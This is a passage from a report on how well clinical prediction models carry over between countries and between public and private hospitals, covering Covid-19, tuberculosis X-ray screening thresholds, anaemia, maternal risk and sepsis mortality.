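| Oxford, then Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Oxford, then Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Ho Chi Minh City only | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Hanoi only | 0.608 | 0.662 |

Data from a few hundred local patients improved the model more than the Oxford data did. The Oxford data clearly helped in Ho Chi Minh City, raising the AUROC of the locally trained network by 0.043, but in Hanoi the network trained only on the hospital's own patients did about as well as any other. A network from the other Vietnamese hospital also did better than the unchanged Oxford network, although the two hospitals have similar patients as well as being in the same country.

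Even networks trained specifically for these patients reached only about 0.66, well below the British figures, which suggests that the task was difficult. In Ho Chi Minh City, transfer learning closed 0.13 of the gap of about 0.21 between Vietnam and Britain. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the patients there are harder to tell apart, although a hospital with several thousand training patients might close more of it.

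These improvements would have made little difference to doctors. A network trained only in Ho Chi Minh City had a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of about 34%. At that hospital's prevalence, about 79% of flagged patients would have Covid-19, compared with 75% of all patients. Doctors have also usually diagnosed Covid-19 before a patient reaches intensive care, so a model would be more useful when patients first arrive at hospital.

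The researchers also estimated the 11 missing inputs for each Vietnamese patient by blending values from the most similar British patients. This raised the AUROC of the unchanged Oxford model by 0.013 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.007 in Hanoi. A large gain was unlikely because the estimates added no new measurements of the Vietnamese patients. At British hospitals, which had real measurements, adding the 11 inputs raised the AUROC by up to 0.10. Running the missing blood tests might therefore help more than estimating their results, if the tests can distinguish Covid-19 from the other infections the Vietnamese hospitals treat.

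### Moving models between middle-income countries

Research on drug-resistant tuberculosis suggests that models transfer well between some countries with similar incomes but not others, so national income may not be the main obstacle. Most of the shorter treatments for the disease use antibiotics called fluoroquinolones. Where a clinic has no rapid test for resistance to these drugs, a model could estimate the chance of resistance from the patient's history.

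*Predicting resistance to fluoroquinolones among patients with rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis* (Shao, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reports models built with data on 5,175 patients in Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Romania and Ukraine. About 34% of the patients had fluoroquinolone-resistant infections. Models trained on the pooled data had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.72, while models trained and tested within one country did slightly better and reached 0.8 in some countries. When the researchers tested models on countries left out of training, the drop in AUROC ranged from negligible to more than 0.1, depending on the country and the algorithm.

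A loss of 0.1 is surprising because seven of the eight countries are former Soviet republics, which inherited similar tuberculosis services. The most consistent predictors came from the patient's treatment history, such as whether they had had tuberculosis before. Education, employment and other social factors were more useful in some countries than in others. A model that relied mainly on treatment history might transfer better, but it could be less accurate in countries where social factors help.

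Childhood anaemia allows a cleaner comparison because surveyors use standardised questionnaires in every country. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) used household surveys of 68,856 children under five in 16 low- and middle-income countries, which included a haemoglobin measurement for each child. The models predicted which children had anaemia from data such as age, growth, recent illness, household wealth and the mother's education.

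Models trained and tested within a single country had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.76. When each country in turn was used to test models trained on the other 15, AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. In Guatemala, the AUROC fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.68–0.69. The losses were generally modest, perhaps because the data were uniform and the training countries varied. Switching among four algorithms rarely changed the AUROC by more than 0.04, so performance depended more on the test country than on the type of model.

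Models trained on one country's data and tested on another's gave more variable results. Most of the 240 pairings had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.72, but a few were as low as 0.40. Models from Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti and Bolivia transferred relatively well, while those from Armenia and Jordan transferred poorly. Brima and colleagues suggest that larger and more diverse populations are better for training. Size is not the main reason, because Jordan supplied more children (4,209) than Bolivia (2,233). Models may also transfer well in one direction but not the other, since Ghana was a good source of training data but one of the two countries where outcomes were hardest to predict.

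Haemoglobin rises with altitude, so the surveys adjust each child's haemoglobin result for altitude before classifying the child as anaemic or not. Altitude was also one of the strongest predictors, especially in mountainous countries such as Guatemala and Bolivia. The models may therefore have gained some of their accuracy there by reproducing the adjustment, which would not help in a low-lying country such as Gambia.

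The study also found that the foundation model TabPFN, which makes predictions from a set of labelled examples without further training, may help countries with very little data. With fewer than about 200 local children, it had a higher AUROC than the other algorithms. With almost no local data, its AUROC was about 0.10 to 0.15 higher than that of logistic regression in Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and Gambia, but the gap narrowed with more data. TabPFN was also the best calibrated, but the researchers checked calibration only within countries. In a country that had supplied no data, a different rate of anaemia could make its predicted risks too high or too low.

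### A pregnancy model from Asia in Nigeria

*Knowledge-guided Transfer Prediction In Underrepresented Populations* (2026) warns that models of maternal and newborn health may transfer poorly because risk factors, health systems and the links between them differ between regions. One model sorts pregnant women by risk, using inputs that include age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature. It lost accuracy when researchers took it from Asia to Nigeria. Yesil (2026) summarises that study, published in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*, in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*.

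| | Asian data | 382 records from three Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 96% | 75% |
| Average calibration error | 4.5 percentage points | 23.4 percentage points |

The choice of training data mattered about as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on a collection from the data-sharing sites Kaggle and UCI had an AUROC of 0.920 in the Nigerian hospitals, compared with 0.816 for models trained on a collection from Mendeley. According to Yesil, simpler models such as logistic regression kept their accuracy better than complex combinations of algorithms. Logistic regression had the same advantage when researchers moved models between Dresden and Boston.

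The researchers removed 1,987 duplicate records before testing the models. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* found 562 repeated readings in a dataset of 1,014 records, probably the Kaggle and UCI collection. If copies of a record end up in both the training and test data, a model can score well by memorising them, and its accuracy will then appear to fall on new patients. Removing the copies made the Nigerian comparison fairer, but published results from data that still included them may be too high.

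The model did especially badly among the third of Nigerian women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUROC in that group was 0.581, and it flagged two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk. The group had only about 127 women, so the AUROC's confidence interval is wide (0.43 to 0.73). Some drop in AUROC was likely because these women's glucose levels vary less, which makes one of the model's few inputs less informative. The false alerts may be the larger problem for a clinic with few staff, because each one could lead to an unnecessary test or referral.

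### Accuracy at different levels of national income

Researchers can also look for an effect of income by training one model on patients from rich and poor countries and comparing its accuracy in each group. *Enhancement of Inpatient Mortality Prognostication With Machine Learning* (2025) did this with 7,239 hospital patients at 115 centres who had cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). A random forest used information from the day of admission to predict which patients would die in hospital. Of all the patients, 11% died in hospital.

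| World Bank income group | Share of patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Low and lower-middle | 22.5% | 0.768 |
| Upper-middle | 41% | 0.867 |
| High | 34% | 0.806 |

The AUROC was lowest in the poorest countries, but it was higher in upper-middle-income countries than in high-income ones. These differences are uncertain. The researchers kept a quarter of the patients for testing. If the figures come from that quarter, the poorest group had about 400 patients and perhaps 45 deaths, and its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.68 to 0.85, which includes the high-income result. The model was also trained on patients from all three groups, so the table does not show how it would perform in a new country.

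Survival depends on treatment as well as on a patient's condition at admission. *Global disparities in mortality and liver transplantation*, a study by the same consortium at 90 specialist hospitals in 25 countries, recommends that researchers consider access to services and medicines when studying cirrhosis outcomes. Two patients with the same test results on admission may have very different chances of survival if only one can get a liver transplant. If a model's inputs don't include which treatments are available, its predictions will average over these differences in access.

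A model can also fail when it moves from a poorer country to a richer one. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) trained kidney-disease models on a small public dataset from India and tested them on the MIMIC database from Boston. The AUROC was a perfect 1.00 in 61 test patients from the Indian dataset but at most 0.579 in Boston. Seven of the 24 inputs were not routinely available there, so the researchers filled in each missing input with the same typical value for every patient.

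Kidney disease affected 62.5% of patients in the training population and 23.7% of those in Boston. That difference of 39 percentage points should make the predicted risks too high, but the best model's average calibration error was larger, at 68 points. Since the predictions were too high throughout, the average predicted risk must have been about 92%. Missing inputs and an unrealistically easy training dataset probably explain much of the additional error.

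### Models that kept their accuracy abroad

The cirrhosis model did well in the United States, although nearly two-thirds of its original patients were from low- and middle-income countries. It had an AUROC of 0.859 in 28,670 US veterans, compared with 0.815 in the international test patients. The veterans were older, 96% of them were men, and most had milder liver disease. These differences may have made them easier to rank by risk, so the higher AUROC doesn't mean that the model suited them better.

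Other liver models have transferred well between countries. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe one that predicts serious liver problems in patients cured of hepatitis C. Researchers built it on 913 patients in South Korea, and its C-index was 0.86 in 1,264 patients from Hong Kong and France. Another model, for liver cancer in people being treated for hepatitis B, ranked patients by risk about equally well in Korean and mostly white groups. For each model, the groups had the same disease and similar treatment, which probably helped.

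In the same review, a program that looks for cancer in images from inside the bile ducts had an AUROC of 0.904 in 135 examinations at 14 centres in six countries. But the researchers tested it on selected images, and continuous video from a routine examination would be harder. The hepatitis C model was tested only in wealthy places, so its success is weak evidence of how it would do in a poorer country.

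Models can also fail when they are moved to wealthy hospitals. Baydili and colleagues report on three blood-based models that predict how patients with Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, will respond to three drugs. Their AUROCs were 0.86 to 0.89 in the original patients. In a separate group from Oxford, two had an AUROC of 0.75, but the third, for adalimumab, had an AUROC of 0.25, meaning it tended to give higher scores to the patients who did not respond.

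Intensive-care scores developed in high-income countries, such as APACHE II, usually ranked patients well in low- and middle-income countries, although their calibration was often poor. These scores predict death, and very low blood pressure or loss of consciousness is dangerous anywhere. The Oxford model's task in Vietnam was harder because it involved distinguishing one infection from others that cause similar changes in the blood.

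### Where the training data come from

The countries that supply the most training data do not always need the models most. In maternity care, Foo and colleagues find that the United States and China lead in patents, publications and model development. Intensive care models depend even more on one country, since most of the externally tested ones described earlier used data from a single Boston hospital.

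Models built in Africa often depend on small, local datasets. *Maternal Risk Prediction Models in Africa*, a review of models for complications and deaths in pregnancy, found that most used past records from health facilities and that few researchers had tested them in varied settings. Such records leave out women who never reach a clinic, who may be at the highest risk. The models also did not consistently include social conditions and features of the health system, which can affect whether a woman gets care in time.

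International datasets can also represent countries unevenly. The anaemia study included 9,987 children from Guatemala and 9,002 from the Democratic Republic of Congo, together more than a quarter of the total, but only 1,313 from Armenia. Larger samples have more influence on a model trained on the pooled data unless researchers adjust for sample size. The surveys cover households that rarely use hospitals, but they lack the repeated blood tests and treatment records that many hospital models need.

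Some poorer countries now have enough records to train large models of their own. Researchers at the Ifakara Health Institute in Tanzania describe a model that predicts high blood pressure disorders in pregnancy from 337,027 routine antenatal records. The records cover 187,438 women in 23 regions and come from a national system for community health services. The researchers then tested the best of five algorithms on more than 120,000 additional records. With this much data, they could check whether the model is as accurate in remote districts as in cities by comparing results across regions.

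## Tuberculosis detection from chest X-rays in national programmes

Tuberculosis screening is the best-documented use of deep learning in the public health programmes of low- and middle-income countries. An estimated 10.7 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2024 and 1.23 million died, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world’s deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026). Sung and colleagues, who ran the Ugandan study described at the start, write that more than 3 million cases a year are never reported to health authorities. Chest X-rays can find many of these people, including some who feel well, but the worst-affected countries have few radiologists to read them. By March 2026, software was reading X-rays for tuberculosis in more than 22 countries supported by the Global Fund, a large international funder of tuberculosis programmes.

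Independent researchers have tested the main products in several countries. The better products usually rank people well wherever they are used, but thresholds transfer much less reliably. A threshold taken from an earlier study can miss a third of the cases in a new population.

### From X-ray to treatment

A screening team takes a digital chest X-ray, and software scores it. If the score reaches the threshold, the person coughs up sputum for a laboratory test, usually Xpert, which detects the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria. People who test positive start treatment.

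A false alert therefore leads to a sputum test and some worry, but rarely to months of unnecessary antibiotics. A missed case is worse, because the person goes home untreated and may infect others. Some people also drop out before testing is complete. In Uganda, about one in ten of those asked for sputum did not provide any.

Each sputum test also shows whether a person with a known score has tuberculosis, so a programme collects local evidence about its threshold during routine screening. But it collects little evidence about people who score below the threshold, because it seldom tests them.

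### Twelve products on the same X-rays

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 commercial products on X-rays of 774 people from South Africa's national survey of 2017–2019. Of these people, 258 had tuberculosis according to Xpert or a laboratory culture. The AUROC was about 0.90 for the best two products and below 0.8 for the worst three. The table shows the best two products and four others, with every score on a scale from 0 to 1.

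| Product | AUROC | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.90 | 0.07 | 68% | 80% |
| Nexus | 0.90 | 0.48 | 67% | 89% |
| qXR | 0.88 | 0.18 | 62% | 81% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 63% | 86% |
| ChestEye | 0.84–0.86 | 0.08 | 61% | below 50% |
| CAD4TB | 0.84–0.86 | 0.03 | 56% | 64% |

Lunit and Nexus were almost equally accurate at ranking people by their likelihood of having tuberculosis. But manufacturers score X-rays differently, and Nexus needed a threshold about seven times higher than Lunit's to find the same share of cases. A programme that replaced Nexus with Lunit and kept a threshold of 0.5 would find 80% of cases instead of 89%.

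The same threshold for the same product also found a smaller share of cases in South Africa than in other studies. In an earlier evaluation, CAD4TB had 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 0.50, but the same version at that threshold found only 64% of cases in South Africa. Qin and colleagues also tried thresholds that had found more than 95% of cases in a study where 72% of the people were 55 or older. In South Africa, those thresholds found 83% of cases with qXR, 76% with InferRead and 66% with CAD4TB.

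AUROC can stay the same while sensitivity at a fixed threshold falls. Suppose that scores in people with tuberculosis follow a normal distribution, and that the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below their mean. The software then detects Φ(1.28), or 90%, of cases. If everyone's score is 0.92 standard deviations lower in a new population, the same threshold detects Φ(0.36), or 64%. The AUROC is unchanged because the scores are still in the same order. Scores could be lower in a community survey than in a clinic, for example, because the survey finds people at an earlier stage of the disease.

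A software update can have the same effect. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of this software, describes a comparison of two versions of Lunit. The typical score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 with the newer version. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 46% to 23%, so the share of people without tuberculosis who were sent for a test rose from 54% to 77%. With a new threshold that brought sensitivity back to 90%, the newer version was not significantly more specific than the older one.

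Models can also become less accurate at ranking X-rays by likelihood of tuberculosis when the images come from a new source. Chen and colleagues cite an early research model whose AUROC fell from 0.85 on images from its own source to 0.71 on images from elsewhere. They also cite a more encouraging study of people with symptoms in five countries, where CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Because the researchers chose the threshold using the same patients, this is evidence that CAD4TB's ranking works in those countries, but not that the threshold would work in another country.

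### The cost of finding one more case

In Uganda, Sung and colleagues asked for sputum from people with scores as low as 0.1, so their data show what a programme gains by lowering its threshold. The next table applies their results to 10,000 people, assuming that everyone asked gives a usable sample and that 0.1% of people with scores below 0.1 have tuberculosis.

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Share of all cases | Extra tests for each extra case |
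|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 232 | 55 | 62% | – |
| 0.5 | 538 | 66 | 75% | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1,694 | 80 | 91% | 83 |
| None (test everyone) | 10,000 | 88 | 100% | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5, the manufacturer's recommendation, to 0.1 finds 14 more people with tuberculosis but requires more than three times as many tests. Sung and colleagues' estimates of sensitivity, 79% and 90%, differ slightly from those in the table because they include only people screened after the team lowered its threshold to 0.1.

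The better threshold depends on whether the programme is short of sputum tests or X-rays. If it has 1,000 sputum tests and no limit on X-rays, a threshold of 0.5 lets it screen about 18,600 people and find 123 cases. With a threshold of 0.1, the tests run out after about 5,900 people and 47 cases. But if the programme has plenty of tests and can X-ray only 10,000 people, the lower threshold finds more cases.

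The AUROC would drop from 0.92 to 0.83 if 0.3% of the untested low scorers had tuberculosis instead of 0.1%. The effect is so large because about 83% of the people screened scored below 0.1. At the higher rate, these low scorers would include 25 cases per 10,000 people screened instead of eight, and sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 would fall from 90% to 75%.

The lower assumption has better support, because it agrees with another Ugandan study that tested everyone's sputum. The higher figure is the estimated prevalence in Uganda as a whole, so using it assumes that people with nearly clear X-rays had the same risk as the average Ugandan. That seems pessimistic, although the team chose areas where it expected a lot of tuberculosis.

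Some tuberculosis cases may not be detectable from X-rays at any practical threshold. In a study in rural South Africa cited by Chen and colleagues, expert radiologists read the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis as normal.

Specificity also depends on who is tested. At about 90% sensitivity, qXR had a specificity of 62% in South Africa and 84% in Uganda. The South African comparison included only people who had symptoms or whose X-ray had looked abnormal to a doctor, which left out the healthy people with clear X-rays, who are easiest for the software to rule out. Sung and colleagues think this explains why their specificity was higher than in earlier studies, so the gap is weak evidence that qXR works better in Uganda.

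### People for whom one threshold works badly

Tuberculosis can leave scars that look like active disease on an X-ray. In South Africa, the qXR software at a threshold of 0.5 had a specificity of 87% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 37% in people who had. Separate thresholds did not solve the problem, because the software ranks people with scarred lungs less accurately. When the threshold was set to find 90% of cases in each group, specificity was 66% in people who had never had tuberculosis (threshold 0.14) and 33% in people who had (threshold 0.34). For people with past tuberculosis, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the X-ray with earlier ones or taking medical history into account.

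Eleven of the 12 products also performed worse in people aged 55 or older than in those under 35. Past tuberculosis may be part of the reason, since older people have had more time to catch the disease.

The evidence on HIV is less clear. HIV can weaken the immune system so much that tuberculosis causes fewer of the usual changes on an X-ray. In the South African study, most products had a lower AUROC in people with HIV, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 65 people had both HIV and tuberculosis, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Chen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which sensitivity was about 13 percentage points lower in people with HIV for older versions of CAD4TB and qXR, but not for Lunit. In a later Zambian study, sensitivity was 82% in people with HIV and 90% in people without it. They conclude that a low score should never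 delay a sputum test for someone with HIV who needs one.

Among inpatients in Lima, qXR found about 91% of tuberculosis cases, but its specificity was only 32% to 44%, probably because so many of the other patients also had lung disease. A similar problem affected the Oxford Covid-19 model in Vietnamese intensive-care units.

Sung and colleagues tried setting thresholds by age and sex. Tuberculosis was four times as common in men as in women in their study. It was about equally common in people under and over 40, but the older group was almost three times as likely to have a score of at least 0.1. The same score therefore meant different risks depending on age and sex. A man under 40 had a 2% chance of testing positive at a score of 0.47, while a woman of 40 or older had the same chance at a score of 0.89.

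Using four thresholds instead of one raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. This finds fewer than two extra cases per 10,000 people screened, but it takes little extra work because the team already knows everyone's age and sex. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same people, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

### Setting a threshold in Manila

A programme can also set its threshold from its own referral rates and laboratory capacity. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières did this in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila. Its team worked from a truck with an X-ray machine and used CAD4TB, which scores X-rays from 0 to 100.

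1. Before introducing the software, the team collected 641 X-rays that radiologists had already read. The radiologists had sent 224 of these people (35%) for a sputum test.
2. The team ran the software on the same X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have referred the same number of people. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.
3. It worked out how many people it could refer. The laboratory could handle 30 samples a day from people with high scores, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the limit was about 35%.
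4. Two weeks later the software was referring 37.5% of people, and the team raised the threshold to 28.
5. After eight months, it checked how many sputum tests were positive in each range of scores. Only seven of 473 people with scores from 28 to 31 had tested positive (1.5%), compared with 12 of 347 with scores from 32 to 35 (3.5%). The team raised the threshold to 32, and referrals fell to about 25%.

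The sputum results from those eight months also show what other thresholds would have done.

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Extra tests for each extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (manufacturer's recommendation) | 639 | 252 | – |
| 50 | 854 | 291 | 6 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 17 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 57 |

The manufacturer's threshold would have missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 saved 402 tests and would have missed seven cases. The team could instead have kept the lower threshold and paid for more tests, and it did buy two more Xpert machines during the project.

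This method needs only a few hundred old X-rays and the results that a programme collects anyway, but it gives almost no information about people with low scores. People who scored under the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms, so the 340 cases are not all the cases among the people screened. The real sensitivity at a threshold of 28 is therefore unknown, and the manufacturer's threshold missed at least 26% of cases. Matching the radiologists' referral rate also doesn't guarantee that the software refers the same people. Testing a random sample of people with low scores, as Chen and colleagues recommend, would show roughly how many cases a threshold misses.

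Staff at first resisted a higher threshold because they did not want to miss anyone. Carnimeo and colleagues report that the results for each range of scores helped to persuade staff. They still lost some confidence when the software gave a low score to an X-ray that looked abnormal to them. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, a companion study based on interviews and group discussions, found that community members had mixed views on whether such a "high-tech" tool was reliable.

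### The World Health Organization's position

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) conditionally recommended that programmes may use software in place of human readers of chest X-rays, for both tuberculosis screening and triage, in people aged 15 or older. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline.

Screening looks for tuberculosis in people who have not sought care, and usually fewer than 5% of them have it. Triage sorts patients who come to a clinic, and typically 10% to 20% of them have it. According to the *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, WHO's experts considered the two uses separately, partly because people found by screening tend to have earlier disease, which may need a different threshold.

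For each use, the experts had three independent evaluations of the software products CAD4TB, Lunit and qXR. In each evaluation, each product's threshold was set to give 90% sensitivity, and the experts compared the resulting specificity with that of human readers. The ranges for software and human readers overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference between them. Because the threshold was reset for each group of patients, the comparison supports the software's ranking of patients but not any particular threshold.

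WHO does not recommend a universal threshold. Its evaluations found that accuracy varied widely between settings even with the same product and threshold, so it considers it essential to "calibrate" the threshold for each setting and population. This differs from the usual meaning of calibration in prediction research, because the programme changes only the threshold. The scores stay the same and still do not represent probabilities. WHO provides a study protocol and an online tool that calculates sensitivity and specificity at each threshold.

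Such a study needs many confirmed cases. Qin and colleagues give the toolkit's minimum as 138, which comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, a programme needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138

people with tuberculosis. In a clinic where 15% of patients have the disease, it would find them by testing about 920 people. At the rate in the Ugandan example, it would have to test the sputum of about 15,600. Carnimeo and colleagues consider WHO's method the most rigorous one, but too demanding for some programmes, which is why they developed their own.

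WHO has since moved from recommending a type of software to assessing individual products. In 2024 it invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent testing by the diagnostics organisation FIND. Six products met WHO's standards for screening people aged 15 or older, according to the June 2025 announcement reprinted in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still advised a confirmatory test before treatment and did not recommend the software for children under 15.

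On 25 September 2026, WHO (2026) extended its prequalification programme to tuberculosis screening technologies. Prequalification is an independent check of a product's quality, safety and performance. UN agencies, donors and governments use the list of prequalified products to decide what to buy (Europa Press, *La OMS amplía su programa de precalificación de dispositivos médicos con anticonceptivos*, 2026). The list would help a health ministry choose a product, but the ministry would still need to set a threshold for its own population.

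In July 2026 the Global Drug Facility, which buys tuberculosis supplies in bulk for national programmes, invited software companies to apply as preselected suppliers. Applications close on 31 December 2026, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026).

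## Public and private hospitals

A model built in public hospitals may be wrong in private ones, and vice versa, even if both treat the same diseases in the same city. In Latin America and South Africa, patients in public hospitals are often sicker on arrival and more likely to die, so a model trained on private patients will probably underestimate their risk. It is much less clear how well such a model would rank public patients by risk, because hardly anyone has trained a model in one sector and tested it in the other.

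### What "public" means in five countries

The word can describe who owns a hospital or who pays for the care, and the two don't always match.

| Country | Public hospitals | Private hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Free to everyone through the Unified Health System (SUS) | Treat insured and paying patients, and often SUS patients too |
| India | Government hospitals, free or cheap | Provide more than half of hospital care, often to patients who pay for it themselves |
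| South Africa | Serve most of the population | Serve mainly the minority with private insurance |
| United Kingdom | National Health Service hospitals, which handle nearly all emergencies | Mostly do planned operations |
| United States | Belong to federal, state or local government | Treat many patients with public insurance, and some are safety-net hospitals |

In Brazil, who owns a hospital can matter a great deal even when the payer is the same. *Epidemiology of sepsis in Brazil* covers hospital stays that SUS paid for between 2006 and 2015. Among these stays, 55.5% of sepsis patients in public hospitals died, compared with 37.0% in private ones. A model that recorded only the payer would miss this difference. Studies also define public hospitals differently. Conde, Silva and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Sepsis Treatment and Outcomes between Public and Private Hospitals*, counted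 a hospital as public if SUS was its main source of revenue, regardless of who owned it.

### How the sectors differ

Patients in public hospitals may arrive later in their illness. *Health inequities in the diagnosis and outcome of sepsis in Argentina* followed 809 patients in 49 intensive-care units. The typical public-hospital patient had symptoms for 48 hours before admission, compared with 24 hours in private hospitals, although both groups lived about the same distance from the hospital. Public-hospital patients were also eight years younger on average but had more long-term illnesses. *Prevalence and outcomes of sepsis in children* reports that Latin American children with sepsis had an average of 2.1 failing organs in public hospitals and 1.1 in private ones. Correcting a prediction model for how common the outcome is cannot account for such differences in severity.

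Crowding affects who gets an intensive-care bed, so it also affects any model that predicts intensive-care admission. About half of Brazil's 45,848 intensive-care beds are available to patients in the public system (SUS), according to *One Year of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in Brazil*, although only 20–25% of people have private cover. Where beds are scarce, doctors may keep them for the sickest patients, which changes the unit's case mix.

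Differences in staffing and treatment change what happens to a patient after the prediction. *Assessment of mortality due to severe SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Corrêa, Midega and colleagues, 2025) compared patients with Covid-19 in two public and two private Brazilian hospitals. In intensive care, 48% of private patients received high-flow nasal oxygen, compared with 18% of public patients. Among patients on ventilators, 34% died in the private hospitals and 65% in the public ones. A model that uses ventilation as an input would give it a very different weight depending on the sector it was trained in.

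Some patients also move between sectors. *Difference in Patient Outcomes Coming From Public and Private Hospitals* (Amorim, Santana and colleagues, 2012) covers a private intensive-care unit in Brasília that took 1,614 patients from private hospitals and 75 from public ones over two years. Those 75 are unlikely to be typical of public patients, because they had to survive long enough for someone to find them a place. Transfers can also split a patient's record between hospitals. If the first hospital keeps the early test results and records a live discharge, the data used to train a model there may list a patient who died elsewhere as a survivor.

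Public and private hospitals also differ in their record-keeping. In Conde and colleagues' study, which used data from 2003–04, staff met the target for measuring lactate in 15% of public patients with sepsis and 56% of private ones. In public hospitals, staff typically recorded the diagnosis six hours after an organ began to fail, compared with three hours in private hospitals. A model that gives an alert four hours before the recorded diagnosis would therefore typically give it one hour before the organ began to fail in a private hospital, but two hours after in a public one.

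Hospitals that bill an insurer for each diagnosis or procedure have a reason to record every one, while hospitals with a fixed budget may record only what staff need for care. If a model counts an unrecorded illness as absent, patients at the fixed-budget hospitals will look healthier than they are. Outcomes can also be missing. In *Predicting Colorectal Cancer Recurrence and Patient Survival Using Supervised Machine Learning Approach*, a South African study, researchers lost track of 17 patients, 71% of whom came from public hospitals. Seventeen patients are too few to change the study's results much, but larger losses could leave deaths in one sector uncounted.

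### Covid-19 deaths in 3,991 Brazilian hospitals

Brazil's health ministry keeps a registry of severe respiratory infections that covers both public and private hospitals. In *Comparing COVID-19 risk factors in Brazil using machine learning*, Baqui, Marra and colleagues (2021) used the registry's records of 231,112 people hospitalised with confirmed Covid-19 between February and September 2020. They trained gradient-boosted trees to predict death in hospital from 30 inputs, including age, symptoms, long-term illnesses, education, distance to the hospital and whether the hospital was public or private. Another input measured crowding by dividing the number of patients admitted that week by the hospital's total respiratory admissions in 2019.

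The overall AUROC was 0.813, compared with 0.766 for logistic regression.

| | Private hospitals | Public hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 47,978 | 183,134 |
| Died in hospital | 25.3% | 41.0% |
| AUROC | 0.843 | 0.799 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.832–0.851 | 0.795–0.802 |

Baqui and colleagues trained the model on patients from both sectors and chose the 20% of patients for testing at random, so most hospitals probably had patients in both the training and test data. The AUROCs therefore compare how well one model ranks patients within two sectors it was trained on, and do not measure how performance changes when a model moves from one sector to the other. A model trained only on private patients could have an AUROC below 0.799 in public hospitals.

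The researchers' suggestion that the model may do worse in some groups because it has too little data on them can't explain the gap between the sectors, since public hospitals supplied almost four times as many patients as private ones. Public patients may have been more alike in their recorded risks. By Austin and Steyerberg's formula, a model with correct risks in both sectors would produce these two AUROCs if the standard deviation of its log-odds scores were about 20% larger among private patients (1.42 instead of 1.19). Another possibility is that the registry left out information that mattered more in public hospitals. It had no measure of how ill patients were on arrival, such as blood pressure or breathing rate.

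Poor calibration is the more obvious danger. The odds of death were 0.695 in public hospitals and 0.339 in private ones, a ratio of 2.05. A model trained on private patients might predict a 25% risk of death, or odds of 0.333, for a patient in a public hospital. If the ratio applied to that patient, the odds would be 0.333 × 2.05 = 0.683, and the risk 0.683 / 1.683, or about 41%. A doctor who acted only on risks above 30% would fail to act if they relied on the predicted 25%.

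The correction would be smaller in South Africa. *Using generalized structured additive regression models* reports that 24.9% of Covid-19 patients in public hospitals died, compared with 17.5% in private ones, an odds ratio of 1.56. Multiplying the odds by that ratio would raise the same 25% risk to 34%.

### Patients and hospitals in the same ratio

The ratio of 2.05 compares all patients in public hospitals with all those in private ones, so it includes differences between the patients as well as any effect of the hospital. Applying the full ratio would double-count any patient differences already covered by the model's inputs. Age alone does not explain the gap, because mortality was higher in public hospitals in every age group. Region and education could explain part of it. About half of patients in the North died, compared with 32% in the South, and 61% of patients who could not read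 died, compared with 22% of those with higher education.

Corrêa and colleagues' study avoids some of these differences because one organisation ran all four hospitals and used the same treatment protocol in each. The typical score on SAPS 3, a severity scale for intensive-care patients, was 47 in the public units and 46 in the private ones. The standard SAPS 3 equation converts those scores to risks of death of about 13% and 12%. Yet among the study's 5,790 patients, 40.3% of those in the public units died, compared with 16.4% of those in the private units. After adjustment for SAPS 3, other illnesses, frailty and a separate organ-failure score, the odds of death were still 2.96 times as high in the public units (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 4.51).

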